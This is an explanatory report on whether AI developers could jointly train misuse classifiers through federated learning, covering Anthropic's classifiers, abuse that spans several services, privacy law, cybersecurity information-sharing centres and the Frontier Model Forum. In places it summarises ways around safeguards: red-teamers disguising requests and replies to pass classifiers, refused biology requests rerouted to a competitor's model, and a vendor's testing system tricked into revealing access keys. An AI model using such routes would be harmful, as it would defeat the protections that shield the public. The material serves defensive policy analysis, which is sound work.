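# Can AI developers jointly train misuse classifiers without pooling user data?

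## What is a misuse classifier, and why not simply pool the data?

Companies that offer large language models to the public, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, prohibit uses such as fraud, malware and help with biological weapons. To enforce these rules, they run misuse classifiers, which are models that score how likely a prompt, reply, conversation or account is to involve prohibited use. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the developer blocks the reply, sends the case for closer review, or closes the account.

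Each developer builds its misuse classifiers largely alone, using its own rules and what it sees of its own users. But people who misuse AI often use several developers' models. One proposed response is for competing developers to train classifiers together, or share the signals behind them, without sharing their users' conversations. The best-known technique for this is federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. This is less direct than pooling the data, so it makes sense only if developers would benefit from each other's data and cannot simply pool it.

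### What goes in and what comes out

Misuse classifiers differ in what they check. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it. An exchange classifier checks the two together. Account-level systems check everything one customer has done over days or weeks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get help that a model's safeguards should refuse. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor had separate input and output classifiers, and paid testers got past them by scattering a request through harmless-looking text or by having the model disguise its reply. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts.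 Against a single classifier that reads the input and output together, they found 2 in about 226,000 attempts, roughly half the rate, though a rate based on two findings is uncertain.

The production version works in two stages. A "linear probe" first scores every exchange, using numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. In simplified form the score is

p = σ(w · a + b)

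where a is the list of those internal numbers, w and b are parameters learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe costs almost nothing to run. When its score passes a threshold, a second and more expensive classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this arrangement on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. The probe's parameters fit the internals of one Claude model, so a rival could not install them in its own.

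Both stages learn from labelled examples. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses examples with three parts: a prompt, a short reason, and the label "safe" or "unsafe". In the standard method, the penalty is −log p for a misuse example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the classifier's estimated probability of misuse. Training adjusts the parameters until the average penalty stops falling. The developer then picks the threshold. Anthropic calibrated several of its classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

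The labelled examples need not come from users. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. This weakens the case for sharing real conversations, though Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

Some misuse is not visible in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as people looking for a partner. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible inside a conversation. OpenAI's investigators face the same difficulty with requests to translate text or fix code, so they judge patterns of behaviour rather than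 isolated exchanges, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

### Why rare examples are valuable

Two rates describe how well a classifier works. The true positive rate is the share of misuse it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are misuse, and its classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. One day then looks like this:

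| | Misuse | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, although the classifier labels about 99.9% of conversations correctly. The base rate of misuse is so low, with 100,000 harmless conversations for every case of misuse, that even a tiny error rate on harmless conversations produces many more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 105,000.

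The classifier has to separate misuse from the harmless requests that most resemble it. For example, it must tell a would-be poisoner's question from a virologist's. Any large developer has plenty of harmless conversations but few confirmed cases of misuse. It would learn most from the five missed cases, but it does not know which they are. Having few confirmed cases also makes the classifier's performance hard to measure. If a developer has only 20 confirmed examples of some kind of misuse, each additional miss lowers the estimated true positive rate by five percentage points.

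Examples also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. It used public collections because privacy restrictions made developers' own traffic unavailable. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

The same experiment also suggests that developers may not need each other's data. When the researchers retrained their detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, the miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A developer can apparently keep up with gradual changes in attacks by itself. But the method failed on attacks wholly unlike the earlier ones, and the data covered only hand-written, single-message jailbreaks by people who were not trying to evade the detector. Another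 developer's data is likely to be most useful when it contains attacks that the first developer has not yet seen.

### The kinds of misuse signal

A misuse signal is any information that helps detect misuse. Developers could exchange many kinds of signals without sharing whole conversations. The table is ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

| Signal | What it is | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
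| Attack description | An account of a method, without any user's words | That someone has tried the method |
| Synthetic example | An invented prompt that imitates known misuse | What the developer looks for, and perhaps traces of real prompts |
| Hash | A short code computed from a prompt or file, identical for identical items | Whether two parties hold the same item, and the item itself if it is easy to guess |
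| Account indicator | An email address, IP address, payment detail or web domain | Who may be behind an account |
| Labelled prompt | A user's own words with a verdict attached | What that person asked, and often something about them |
| Full conversation | Every prompt and reply | Whatever the user disclosed, together with the model's output |

Developers already publish some of these. Anthropic summarised the activity of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then reduced the summaries to 13,873 actions under 482 standard attack techniques. Anyone can study the result without reading what customers wrote. Account indicators can be just as informative. OpenAI found that other researchers had reported phishing messages sent from the address linked to one ChatGPT account.

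The misuse signals that reveal a lot about users tend to be the ones a text classifier can use. The classifier learns from wording, so it can learn a great deal from labelled prompts and conversations but nothing from an IP address. A trained classifier's parameters are also a misuse signal. It is harder to determine how much they reveal about the training examples, and the case for federated learning partly depends on the answer.

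### Abuse that crosses from one service to another

Developers' threat reports from 2025 and 2026 document several cases of one group using more than one company's models. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it named "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation by the same actor. OpenAI made the connection by reading Anthropic's published report, after each company had investigated its own part.

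Misuse can continue after one model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described using locally run Chinese models in such operations.

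The clearest case for sharing comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected developers, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. Still, the competitor was receiving the kind of prompts that Anthropic's classifier had been trained to block, and it had no access to Anthropic's verdicts. A jointly trained classifier could have helped the competitor detect those prompts, provided it wanted to block the same kinds of requests.

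It would have helped less with the dating apps, because the studio used each company's model for a different task. Claude handled the conversations, about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while a smaller model suggested replies for paid human workers and an image model made the profile pictures. A classifier trained on the conversations would not have recognised the picture requests. Account indicators would have been more useful, and Anthropic passed details to the other providers.

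Stolen credentials create another link between services. One Russian-speaking group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's access keys for several providers' models, then used those keys to run further attacks. Traffic sent with stolen keys appears to each provider to come from a legitimate customer.

These cases show that cross-service abuse happens, but not how common it is, because developers choose what to publish and Anthropic describes its own selection as notable rather than typical. Some abusers also move to models that no arrangement between developers would cover. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, describes one actor who abandoned a model that refused and finished the task on an uncensored version. When someone runs an openly released model on their own hardware, no developer sees the prompts.

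### Why developers do not pool conversations

The simplest remedy would be for every developer to send its labeled conversations to a shared database and train on the combined data. There are several obstacles to this, some firmer than others.

European data protection law is among the strictest. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Article 6 requires a legal basis for each use, so if a company shares data with a competitor, both need one. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which the regulation's recitals recognise as including fraud prevention and network security, so the law leaves room for sharing signs of abuse. But the company must show that the processing is necessary and that users' interests do not override its own, which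 is hard to do for whole conversations if a less revealing signal would be enough. Training also requires harmless examples, so most of the pooled data would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Where that data concerns health, politics or sexuality, Article 9 adds a further condition that legitimate interests alone cannot meet.

In the United States, the main federal limit on pooling user data is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions that include user consent and protecting the provider's own rights or property. It is debatable how far the act covers chatbots. The act is more lenient about records about a customer, which a provider may give to private parties, so a developer can share an account indicator with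 a rival more easily than it can share a prompt.

Contracts also limit what developers can pool. A developer that serves a business customer is often a "processor" under European law, which means it may handle the data only on the customer's instructions. Some customers also buy "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no prompts or replies once it has answered. That leaves no data to pool or to use later for federated learning. The biology platform that Anthropic uncovered used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

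Pooling conversations could also expose commercial secrets. Business conversations contain customers' source code and plans, as well as the model's answers, which a competitor can use to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one such campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, and describes laboratories buying transcripts from resellers for the same purpose. A shared pool would give every participant comparable material. American trade secret law also protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

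Anthropic's distillation cases also show that user conversations can contain personal and company data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its answers, and that these conversations included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. It considers this use of the conversations "likely inconsistent with privacy laws". Anthropic is a competitor harmed by the distillation, but its description of what the conversations contained does not depend on that legal judgement.

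Even if every user consented, some conversations would be too dangerous to share. A database of the most serious biological misuse would contain the questions, the jailbreaks that worked and, where safeguards had failed, the answers. Anthropic left the specific agents and techniques out of the biology cases it published. If companies shared such a database, a breach at the least secure one could expose all of it.

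## What do rival companies already share, in cybersecurity and in AI?

Banks have exchanged signs of attack with one another since 1999, even though they compete for customers and may not share their records freely. They do not train models together, but their experience is the longest record of which misuse signals rivals will share and how many companies collect signals without contributing any. AI developers began a similar but much smaller exchange in 2025.

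### How an information-sharing centre works

In May 1998, President Clinton issued a directive encouraging the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, through which companies in one sector exchange information about security threats. Private firms ran most of the banking, power and telephone networks, so they would usually see an attack before the government did. The financial sector opened its centre, FS-ISAC, the following year. It now has members in more than 70 countries, and other sectors have set up their own centres.

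To join, a firm applies to the centre, which checks that it is a genuine financial institution. The firm then signs a confidentiality agreement and pays an annual fee that rises with its size.

Suppose staff at a member bank receive emails that imitate a payments company and carry a password-stealing attachment. The bank's security team extracts the sender's address, the web domain the attachment contacts, and a hash of the attachment. It leaves out who received the emails and whether anyone opened them. The team submits the extracted details through the centre's portal, under the bank's name or anonymously, or has software send them in a standard machine-readable format. The centre's analysts compare the report with others, remove anything that would identify the bank, and add context, such as which criminal group uses the method. They then send an alert to the members, whose security systems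 can block the domain immediately.

Each item carries a handling label that limits how far recipients may pass it on. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident response teams maintains:

| Label | Who may see the item |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
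| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, so they depend on the membership agreement and on trust. They specify who may read an item, but not whether a company may train a classifier on an amber item and then run that classifier for millions of customers. Developers that wanted to train on each other's signals would have to write that rule themselves.

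The centre proved useful in September 2012, when attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high", and the banks exchanged the addresses of the machines attacking them. The attackers used much the same network of hijacked web servers against one bank after another, so an address that one bank recorded could help the next. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over a campaign against 46 financial institutions.

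That was close to ideal for sharing because the signal was short, contained nothing about customers, and worked in any bank's defences without adjustment. Most of what ISAC members share is similar, such as account indicators, hashes and attack descriptions. But a text classifier needs examples of wording, and ISACs were not built to exchange large numbers of customers' messages.

### Many receivers, few senders

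The government's own exchange is better documented than the private ones because auditors have examined it. The Department of Homeland Security opened this free service, called Automated Indicator Sharing, in March 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Participants send indicators such as malicious addresses and file hashes, and the service passes them to the other participants, naming the sender only if the sender agrees.

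By mid-2018, only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators, while about 190 were receiving them. *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, examined the following years. Participation grew in 2020, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the service, reported that the number of indicators had risen by more than 162%, but it could not validate that figure. Users in government and industry told the auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on. A security team that receives only an address, for example, cannot tell what the attacker did with it or whether someone else now uses it.

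Participation in the service then fell from about 300 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to the inspector general's report *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024). The number of indicators fell by 93%, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about the transfer. The auditors also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

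So one contributor had apparently supplied most of the volume, although hundreds of organisations had signed up. A jointly trained classifier could have the same imbalance. If one developer provided nearly all the confirmed examples of misuse, the others would in effect be receiving its classifier, and the project would depend on that developer's willingness to keep contributing.

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial threat intelligence companies. Even for 22 attackers that both companies tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators overlapped on average. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one company had it about a month later than the other. These results strengthen the case for sharing, because the companies had recorded mostly different traces of the same attackers, but they are discouraging for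 anyone who buys a single feed.

In a larger experiment during the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect malicious web domains. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly gathered domains that other sources already had. Its automated quality check accepted a domain only if enough established scanners had flagged it, which kept false positives low but filtered out many of the volunteers' own finds. Only a few per cent of the domains on the final blocklist concerned COVID-19, but existing abuse-detection systems covered just 25% of these at the time of listing, compared with 58% of the whole list.

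The coalition therefore added most where the threat was new and specific, but its quality check worked against those contributions. AI developers would also have to choose between quality and novelty. If they accepted only jailbreaks that several of them had already confirmed, the shared collection would contain few errors, but each developer would learn little from it. The retraining experiment by Piet and colleagues suggested that a developer can handle familiar attacks alone but needs help with unfamiliar ones.

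### Why companies take more than they give

Contributing costs something, and the benefit goes to others. Suppose an exchange has n members. Preparing a signal costs its owner c, and the signal is worth b to each of the other members. The group as a whole then gains

(n − 1) · b − c

while the contributor gains only r − c, where r is whatever it receives because it contributed. If all members see the feed regardless of what they put in, r is zero. With six members, a cost of 20 and a benefit of 10 to each recipient, the group would gain 30 from each signal, but the contributor would lose 20. Every member faces the same sum, so a group of self-interested members would share nothing.

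Economists studied this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that sharing lets firms reach a given level of security for less money, but that each firm has reason to free-ride on the others unless something rewards contribution. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more hopeful. They found in their model that sharing is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes, so fierce competition need not rule it out. Both papers are theoretical, and the pattern in Automated Indicator Sharing looks more like the free-riding described in the first paper than the hopeful result in the second.

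For an AI developer, the cost c has several parts. The developer must confirm the case, remove personal details and get legal approval. Sharing a jailbreak also reveals to rivals that the developer's safeguards failed. Until the developer fixes the weakness, each additional person who knows the jailbreak adds risk. If the developer paid for extensive testing, sharing also gives competitors the results for free.

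Some exchanges have countered free-riding by requiring companies to contribute. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, checks suspicious files with dozens of antivirus products. In May 2016, it began requiring antivirus companies to add their own scanners to the public service if they wanted to receive the other products' verdicts through its automated interface. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit association of security companies, requires every member to submit threat data, scores the submissions and sets a minimum.

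VirusTotal is a particularly close parallel because its members exchange their detectors' verdicts rather than the data used to build the detectors. The coordinator of a joint misuse classifier could give each new version only to participants that had sent a model update. But a participant could meet that requirement with updates trained on stale or trivial examples. A coordinator that sees only parameter changes would find contributions harder to score than the Cyber Threat Alliance does, because the Alliance can examine each submitted file.

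Anonymity also helps because it makes reporting a failure less embarrassing, and small groups help because members notice who never contributes. But the two conflict. If contributions are anonymous, nobody can see who is free-riding, and in a group of six, members may be able to tell who shared a jailbreak from the model it was written for.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main exchange among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The Forum had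 also tried a simpler form of sharing. It helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports.

The agreement covers three categories of information, each of which would help a misuse classifier in a different way:

| Category | The Forum's examples | Possible use for a misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Examples of attacks to train on, if members share the actual prompts |
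| Threats | Possible attackers, attack routes, cyber-threat indicators | Leads for account-level systems, but little for a text classifier |
| Capabilities of concern | Model abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, hacking or autonomy | Guidance on which subjects to cover |

The agreement is deliberately limited to national security and public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. It also defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed would probably fall outside both the scope and the definition, since it committed ordinary fraud with requests that looked legitimate. The platform that redirected refused biology requests to a competitor's model fits much better. On present terms, the Forum could support a joint classifier for biological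 or cyber misuse more readily than one for scams or influence operations.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged all three kinds of information in the first year, including "jailbreak repositories". They had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These resources include documents on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for evaluating the answers.

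A repository of jailbreaks is the closest thing to shared training data that developers are known to have exchanged. Each company could add the jailbreaks to its own training set and improve its classifier without joint training. The jailbreaks might contain customers' words if any were taken from live traffic rather than written by paid testers. The Forum has not published where they came from.

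The evaluation datasets address another shortage, that of confirmed cases for testing classifiers. If a developer has only 20 examples of some kind of misuse, each miss lowers its classifier's estimated true positive rate by five percentage points. If six developers each supplied 20 different examples, each miss would lower the estimate by less than one point. Companies could also use shared test items to check whether their systems treat the same borderline question alike. But an item no longer gives a fair test once a developer has trained on it, so members would have to keep the training and evaluation datasets separate.

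The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange has supported its members' efforts to make their models safer. It has published no measured results, such as the number of jailbreaks exchanged, who contributed them, or a classifier's error rates before and after. It also hasn't reported that members have trained a model together. The inspector general could find that Automated Indicator Sharing depended heavily on one contributor because the government ran the service. No outside auditor has published a comparable account of the Forum, so the extent of any free-riding there is unknown.

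The Forum plans to extend the exchange to companies outside its membership, starting with a pilot among other developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller developer, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. These absences matter because abusers can move to whichever service has the weakest safeguards. However, each new participant increases the risk of a leak.

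Later publications have clarified that the Forum's information sharing is separate from incident reporting and incident response. The Forum issued a brief on sharing and responding to incidents on 12 May 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, and spoke on the subject at a US government standards workshop two days later. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuous exchange in all directions, meant for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after something has gone wrong, usually within a deadline. Incident response means containing the damage as it happens.

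The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it advises against designing an exchange that accidentally triggers reporting duties. If a company suspected that each shared jailbreak might count as a reportable incident, its lawyers would review every one. The resulting delay could remove much of the benefit of sharing for a classifier that has to learn about new attacks quickly.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also wants the exchange to stay selective. In his written evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argues that channels for frontier AI should prioritise information that companies can act on, so that a growing volume of technical detail does not bury the important signals. The complaints about context-free indicators in the government's service support his argument. But an exchange that gives human analysts the few significant cases they want may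 not suit a classifier, because training benefits from many varied examples, including failed attacks.

### The distillation episode

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reported to have begun using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that breaches their terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributed this to people familiar with the matter.

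Distillation should be one of the easiest problems for rivals to work on together. Each company is a victim, so it has a direct interest in a better detector. American authorities estimate the losses at billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A campaign can also spread its requests over many accounts and several services, so each company sees only part of the pattern.

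Yet the cooperation did not go far. On 4 June 2026, Meserole told a House subcommittee that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies, but that antitrust concerns had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify it. Members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He does not say this in his written testimony, but he does ask there for clearer guidance on what companies may share, particularly about distillation.

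The accounts differ on how much the companies were doing. A Just Security commentary published after the hearing says that American companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation, and blames fear of antitrust law. Its writers have a stake in that explanation, since they had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject and their institute advised the sponsors of a related bill. They also acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Most likely, the companies exchanged some information about recognising distillation but agreed on no joint response. That would fit both Bloomberg's report, which was about detection, and Meserole's firmest denial, which was about countermeasures.

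Developers who train a misuse classifier together are cooperating to identify misuse, and each could still choose its own threshold and decide what to do with a flagged conversation. If they also agreed to refuse the same requests or ban the same customers, they would be coordinating a response, which the Forum's members had not even discussed for distillation. Leaving those decisions to each developer stays closer to what the members have already attempted.

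The signals proposed for catching distillation would also be useful to an investigator tracing a fraud ring or a hacking group. Just Security cites a list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that includes account indicators, the networks requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, similarly recommended fighting distillation through measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies to monitor for misuse.

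Sharing has limits even here. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September, American developers were warning the authorities about more sophisticated campaigns, and that buying conversations from third parties remained hard to stop. A laboratory that buys transcripts from another company's customers need not send any requests to the model it is copying, so the developers could combine all their records and still find no account belonging to the buyer.

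Distillation also gives developers a stronger motive to contribute than most misuse does. A company that helps catch a distiller protects its own revenue, whereas most of the benefit of stopping a scam goes to people who may never have been the developer's customers. Lawsuits, regulation and their own stated commitments do give developers reasons to care about such misuse, but these incentives are less direct. If rivals were this hesitant about a problem that costs them money, a joint misuse classifier would probably need outside encouragement or a rule that ties access to contribution.

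### Proposals for new institutions

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create an ISAC for AI to spread intelligence on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first ISAC without a sector of its own. The publication also reported that the plan gave roles to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and to the White House's cyber director.

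Progress on the AI-ISAC was slow. At an industry meeting in February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could give no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The government has announced no opening date. In July, the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The president later formed an AI task force that did not include CISA. Experts said the omission could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The future of the 2015 law that underpins cyber threat sharing is also in doubt. In November 2026,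 business groups pressed Congress to renew it for ten years (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

Even a working AI-ISAC might do little for misuse classifiers. Its stated audience is the operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure, who need to know how attackers could compromise the AI systems they use. A developer training a classifier needs examples of misuse by its own customers. These needs overlap when someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a power company, but even then the developer needs the prompts rather than the warning an operator needs. Meserole argues more generally against building new channels from scratch, saying that members already trust the existing ones. He heads an existing channel, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though the AI-ISAC's slow start gives it some support.

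The developers have meanwhile discussed an institution of their own. On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. OpenAI's position contrasts with the caution Meserole described three months earlier, though agreeing on safety standards may carry different legal risks from exchanging intelligence on customers.

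Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it would be modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. The companies at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By late September, they planned to go ahead without it and open the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

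The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors, according to 李's Chinese-language summary of the reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. None of these functions involves exchanging misuse signals or training a classifier. The founders had not settled the membership rules and did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve much, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation.

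The Forum's exchange is voluntary, and no outsider checks who contributes. With accredited auditors, the new authority could require each member to submit a minimum number of confirmed misuse cases, or verify that a participant had trained its model updates on real cases. The published plans include neither measure, and a body founded by three of the largest developers would have to persuade smaller rivals that such requirements were not meant to keep them out. 李 reports that some in the industry already fear the authority's standards could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

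## How can several developers train one classifier without exchanging data?

In federated learning, participants send a coordinator only changes to a shared classifier's parameters, and the coordinator merges these into a new version for everyone. Members of an ISAC or the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, send each other information that people at the other companies can read.

### Federated averaging

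The standard algorithm is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, so that a keyboard, for example, could learn to predict words without anyone uploading their messages. For a misuse classifier, one round would go like this:

1. The coordinator sends every participant the current classifier.
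2. Each participant trains its copy on its own labelled examples, for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each participant returns its model update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more examples, and adds the result to the classifier.

In symbols, the new classifier is

w(t+1) = w(t) + (n₁/n) · Δ₁ + (n₂/n) · Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n) · Δ_K

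where w(t) is the list of the classifier's parameters at the start of round t, K is the number of participants, n₁ is the number of examples that participant 1 trains on, n is the total number of examples, and Δ₁ is participant 1's model update. Because all participants start from the same w(t), the coordinator would get the same result by averaging their retrained classifiers directly.

Suppose developers A, B and C train a classifier together, and one of its parameters starts at 0.4:

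| Developer | Examples | Weight | Value after training | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| B | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. The coordinator averages every other parameter the same way.

In the second round, all three developers start from 0.59. A's examples will probably pull the value up again and B's will pull it down, but each developer now begins from a classifier that reflects the others' data. The coordinator averages the new updates and sends out the result. The rounds continue until the classifier stops improving on test examples.

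If each participant took only one training step per round, using all its data, the result would be exactly the same as one step on the pooled data. This is because the average penalty over the pool is the weighted average of the participants' average penalties. Taking several steps between rounds reduces communication, but the copies of the classifier then diverge, especially if the participants' data differ.

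Participants also have to start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network fitted the full training set better than either original when both had started from the same random parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones. In networks that start differently, the same parameter may serve a different function in each.

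Weighting by data size is questionable for misuse detection, because most of a large developer's examples may be harmless conversations, while a smaller rival may hold more confirmed jailbreaks. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint detector for organisations that run teams of AI agents. Its training method gives each field of activity equal weight so that the largest data holders don't dominate. With equal weights, the parameter in the example would be 0.5 instead of 0.59. Equal weights also remove the incentive for developers to exaggerate how many examples they have.

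### A few companies instead of millions of phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls federated learning among organisations "cross-silo" because it differs so much from the original setting, which used phones. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 participants, whereas a phone system may have up to ten billion devices. A phone usually participates only while it is charging and on wifi, and it will probably take part in a given training run just once. Designers expect at least 5% of phones to drop out of each round.

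AI developers would be far more dependable participants than phones. With their data centres, they could join every round and train a much larger classifier. Because they would know who the other participants are, they could also sign contracts and notice if one stopped contributing.

For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo federated learning projects, many of them in healthcare or finance. Few interviewees considered communication overhead a major challenge, although much of the research aims to reduce it. They were more concerned about legal approval, trust and whether everyone would benefit fairly.

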